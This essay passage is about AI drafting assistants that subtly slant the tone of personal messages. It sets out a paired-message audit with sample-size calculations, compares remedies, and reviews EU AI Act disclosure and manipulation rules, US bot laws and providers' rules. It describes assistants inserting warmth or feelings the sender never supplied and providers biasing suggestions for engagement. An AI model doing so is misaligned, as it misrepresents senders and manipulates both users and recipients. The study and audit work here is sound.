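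Providers would still have more reach than any sender or fraudster. If two people's dating assistants came from the same company, that company would shape both sides of the conversation and influence whether they ever met. A company that earns money from subscriptions might prefer suggestions that keep people chatting over ones that lead them to meet and leave the app. Users would have trouble noticing, because each sees only their own suggestions and a slight bias shows up only across thousands of conversations.

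## Ways to check and limit an assistant's influence

Most messaging assistants let the sender edit, reject or send a draft. This is a good check on plain errors. If a draft says Maya has been thinking of Tom, she knows whether that is true and can delete it if it isn't. A slant is harder to catch because each sentence may be acceptable on its own. Maya judges whether the draft is acceptable, usually without a version of her own to compare it with.

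Her own messages also vary from day to day, so a draft that is slightly too warm still sounds like something she might have written. In Röttger and colleagues' study of political paragraphs, when writers edited the AI's draft, the result was typically about 96% similar to it.

A slant too small to notice can still matter when many people use the same assistant. Suppose people on a dating app agree to meet anyone whose message they rate at least 60 out of 100 for warmth, and that ratings average 60 with a standard deviation of 22. An assistant that adds 2 points raises the share who agree from 50% to about 54%. No sender would notice, but about 36,000 more of every million messages would lead to a meeting.

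### An audit with paired messages

To find such a slant, an auditor has to compare many messages that the same people wrote with and without help. The study of political paragraphs offers a model that researchers could adapt to personal messages:

1. Ask each sender to write about several pairs of similar occasions, such as thanking two friends for a favour. Decide at random which message in each pair the sender writes with the assistant.
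2. Before looking at any results, choose the qualities to measure, such as warmth and anger. Ask senders how strongly they want to convey each one.
3. Have readers rate the messages without telling them about AI, and never show one reader both messages from a pair.
4. Subtract the rating of each unaided message from the rating of its AI-assisted partner, and average the differences.
5. Repeat the audit for different groups of users, such as people writing in a second language, and for each new version of the model.

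In Röttger's study, participants wrote about the same topic twice, always writing their own paragraph first. This matches the two texts more closely, but the first can influence what the writer accepts in the second. Using two similar occasions avoids that influence but adds random variation.

The question about intentions matters because a shift in the ratings isn't always a fault. If Maya is sorry but writes stiffly, an assistant that makes her sound sorrier may give Tom a more accurate idea of how she feels. The auditor should worry when the ratings move away from what senders meant, for example when Maya wants to sound seriously annoyed and readers of the AI-assisted message find her almost cheerful.

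Readers should also rate the AI's unedited drafts, as they did in Röttger's study. Comparing these ratings with those of the edited messages shows how much of the slant senders remove. For comparisons over time, each new group of readers should also rate some of the old messages. Otherwise the auditor might mistake a change in readers' taste for a change in the model.

This audit measures how senders come across. To learn whether an assistant changes what senders believe, researchers would have to ask about their views before the writing task and again some time later, as in the experiments with biased autocomplete.

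### A worked example

Suppose an assistant makes messages seem 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale. The shift is invented, but the spread is based on the study of political paragraphs. Ratings there of how confident a writer seemed had a standard deviation of 24.1 for unaided paragraphs and 20.5 for AI-assisted ones. If the two ratings in a pair varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of √(24.1² + 20.5²), or about 32, so the example uses 30.

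With that much variation, the AI-assisted message in a pair gets the higher rating only about 53% of the time, so a single pair is almost no evidence of a shift. Averaging over n pairs reduces the random variation to 30/√n, the standard error. The true shift probably lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured average. The table shows this range for a measured average of 2.

| Pairs of messages | Standard error | 95% range for the shift |
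|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −57 to 61 |
| 100 | 3.0 | −3.9 to 7.9 |
| 500 | 1.34 | −0.6 to 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| 8,000 | 0.34 | 1.3 to 2.7 |

With 2,000 pairs, the range no longer includes zero, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. An audit of this size would still miss a real 2-point shift about 15% of the time.

Real audits need more messages than this calculation suggests. If 200 people supply ten pairs each, and the differences for each person are slightly correlated (0.1), the 2,000 pairs provide only as much information as about 1,050 independent ones. The range widens to between 0.2 and 3.8.

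Testing many qualities also creates a risk of false positives. Röttger's readers rated 29 qualities, so with the usual 5% threshold, an assistant that changed nothing would still appear to change one or two of them. The researchers therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to about 0.17%. The 2-point result from 2,000 pairs would fail this stricter test, because chance alone would produce it about 0.3% of the time. About 2,200 pairs would be enough to pass.

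Comparing groups requires the most data. An auditor would need 4,000 pairs from each group to measure a 2-point difference between native and non-native speakers as precisely as the overall shift.

### Testing without collecting private messages

An auditor can't simply collect thousands of private messages, because users can't consent on behalf of the people they write to. Maya's conversations with Tom, for example, contain his secrets as well as hers.

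People could donate their conversations to researchers if everyone in them agreed. This would give researchers real messages between friends, but donors would probably hold back the quarrels and apologies that matter most. Donated messages also come with no matching messages written without the assistant, so to get a fair comparison, researchers would have to switch the assistant off for donors in randomly chosen weeks.

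Researchers can use test accounts to study an assistant without private data. They invent users and send the assistant the same requests from each account many times. If accounts that differ only in the user's stated age get drafts that differ in average warmth, the assistant is treating the ages differently. Researchers can repeat the test within hours of a new release. But the test measures only what the assistant drafts, not what people would send after editing, and invented users lack the years of old messages that a personalised assistant could learn from.

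Providers could run by far the largest audits. A company can switch suggestions off at random for a small share of users and publish only the averages. The user's phone could score each message itself, so the text never leaves the phone, and add random noise to the score before reporting it. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 points would largely hide any one person's score, but it would contribute a standard error of only 0.2 points to a comparison of two groups of 500,000 people.

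Software scores need regular checks against human readers' ratings. If the program rates AI prose as warmer than people do, more data won't remove the error. A company testing its own assistant has an interest in a good result, so outside auditors should be able to repeat at least part of the test.

### What each remedy fixes and costs

| Remedy | What it could fix | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
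| Label for the recipient | Ignorance of the AI's role | Lost trust in the sender, and the slant remains |
| Warning to the sender | Ignorance of the slant | Little effect in experiments so far |
| Personalised style | Loss of the sender's voice | Access to old messages, and easier imitation |
| Suggestions only on request | Interrupted thinking | Less convenience |
| Several differing suggestions | A one-sided choice | More reading, and all may share a slant |
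| Training against distortion | The slant itself | Expensive ratings, and drafts that users like less |

A label is the only one of these remedies that tells the recipient AI was used. However, it puts honest senders at a disadvantage, because people trust them less after a disclosure. The wording of the label may matter too. The EU has designed icons for labelling deepfakes and published text, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that people in tests noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified". A similar label on private messages could distinguish corrected text from generated text, in line with the finding that readers mind a little help less than a lot.

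General warnings failed in the experiments on biased autocomplete and political paragraphs. A specific warning, such as "This draft sounds less annoyed than your notes," might work better because it would give Maya something to correct.

Thejaswi and colleagues used a model to show that personalisation can preserve differences between writers, but it only affects style. An assistant that had learned Maya's habits could still suggest an apology she doesn't mean. Because the message would be in her usual lower-case letters without full stops, Tom would lose one of the few clues that she hadn't written it.

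Offering suggestions only on request gives people time to think of their own memories and reasons first. It does less to protect their wording, since people may still prefer the AI's version to one they have already written, as most of Röttger's writers did.

Offering several suggestions helps only if they differ in substance. "Sounds great!", "Love it!" and "Perfect!" all give Maya the same answer, while "I'd love to", "I can't make it" and "I'm still upset about Tuesday" give her a choice. Taking suggestions from several companies' assistants may not provide that variety. In Röttger's study, readers rated 20 qualities on a 100-point scale, and Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all shifted their impressions in the same direction for 18 of them. The average size of the shift was also nearly identical, at 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points.

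Training is the most direct and most expensive remedy. The program that chose among drafts and roughly halved the political exaggeration was trained on 2.9 million ratings of about 10,000 paragraphs. Writers liked the resulting AI text less, and it lost some of the added confidence and clarity along with the exaggeration. In personal messages, false warmth might be tied to politeness in the same way, so training an assistant to remove false warmth might make senders sound curt.

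Showing suggestions only on request and varying them are the best remedies to try first. A company can do both without collecting anyone's messages, and can use the paired audit to check whether they work.

### EU rules on disclosure

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required some disclosure of AI use since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article in detail. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

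The Act doesn't require people who use AI for purely personal purposes to disclose it, so Maya doesn't have to tell Tom about her chatbot. Employers usually don't have to disclose AI use in a private email either. Organisations must label deepfakes and certain texts they publish to inform the public, but this duty doesn't cover a dismissal letter.

The duties that affect private messages fall on the companies that provide the AI. These companies must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text. The rules apply roughly as follows to the levels of help that Maya might use.

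| Level of help | Notice to Tom | Hidden mark in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | None | None |
| Smart reply | None | Usually none, because the text is so short |
| Rewriting for tone | None | Required if style and meaning change, except in very short texts |
| Full draft | None | Required, except in very short texts |
| Assistant that answers by itself | Required from the first message | Required, except in very short texts |

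An AI agent that manages someone's correspondence must reveal that it is an AI and name the person it acts for. If Maya's assistant answered Tom by itself, it would have to tell him this at the start. But when a person reviews the AI's words and sends them herself, the recipient gets no notice. Emilia, who had ChatGPT answer her Tinder matches, could avoid disclosure by pasting in each reply, although her matches would read the same words an agent would have sent. The European Commission warns companies not to use the mere possibility of human review to escape the rule.

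This approach places the strictest duty on assistants that act without the sender, which are the greatest threat according to signalling theory. But it does nothing about fully AI-drafted messages whose senders hide the AI's role, which are far more common in the evidence on personal messages.

The exception for editing covers translation, grammar, spelling and minor polishing, but not a rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning. This distinction may be hard to apply in practice, since Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. A proofreading button could therefore produce text that needs a mark without the user or the company intending it.

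Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026. According to Freshfields, the code calls for a watermark in free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so the limit is about 150 English words. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words that matching software can detect, and a short text has too few words to form a reliable pattern. Most birthday texts are too short to need a watermark, but a letter of condolence might be long enough.

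Even a marked letter looks ordinary, so Tom would have to suspect something and then run the text through a detector. For now he might also have to guess which company's detector to use, because the code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

An amending law changed the timetable shortly before the rules took effect. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It gave systems on the market before August extra time to add marks, but that period ended on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

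### The EU ban on manipulation

Article 50 covers where a text came from, but not whether it misrepresents its sender or sways its user. A separate ban on harmful manipulation is more relevant to those problems. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out the conditions for the Act's ban on manipulative AI, all of which must hold. The AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

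The ban covers manipulation that a system learned in training without anyone intending it. It can also apply when the harm falls on someone other than the person manipulated. If an assistant manipulated Maya, for example, harm to Tom could count.

The last condition excludes most everyday influence. The European Commission's *Recital 29* gives serious effects on health or finances as the main examples of significant harm, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high. An assistant that makes messages 2 points warmer would almost certainly be legal, and an assistant might still be legal even if it led someone to give up an apology and lose a friend as a result.

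The EU AI Act's ban fits fraud better. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a regulator, gives the example of an AI system that impersonates someone to mislead others about who they are dealing with. About a year after the ban began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement.

### State laws in the United States

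American states have mostly written their bot laws for commerce and elections. California's 2018 law forbids using an automated account to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah's law, passed in 2024 and narrowed a year later, requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI when a customer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professionals to disclose it unprompted in high-risk conversations.

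Neither law would require Maya to disclose that a chatbot helped with a letter. If an assistant chatted with Tom by itself, it would have to identify itself in the EU. California's bot law would apply only if the assistant was selling something or seeking his vote.

### Providers' own rules and tests

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant not to flatter users or steer them towards its own agenda, and count selective emphasis as steering. As written, this rules out the kind of slanted autocomplete that researchers built for their experiments. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids manipulation. It also says that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

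Such rules are harder to apply when an assistant writes in a user's name. Anthropic applies its honesty standard to what Claude sincerely asserts, and not to a persuasive essay that a user has asked for, which is reasonable because a user may want to argue a case that Claude wouldn't make itself. But when Maya sends a draft that says "I've been thinking of you", she is asserting it, even though she never asked the assistant to include it. A rule for drafting could require the assistant to ask before adding any feeling or fact that the sender didn't supply.

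Companies report some relevant measurements in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, included tests of sycophancy. These measure how the assistant treats its user, which matters when someone asks for advice about a quarrel, but not how the user comes across to other people. To cover that, a system card would need to report a paired audit, including the average shift in qualities such as warmth and anger, the margin of error, and the share of the shift that senders removed before sending.
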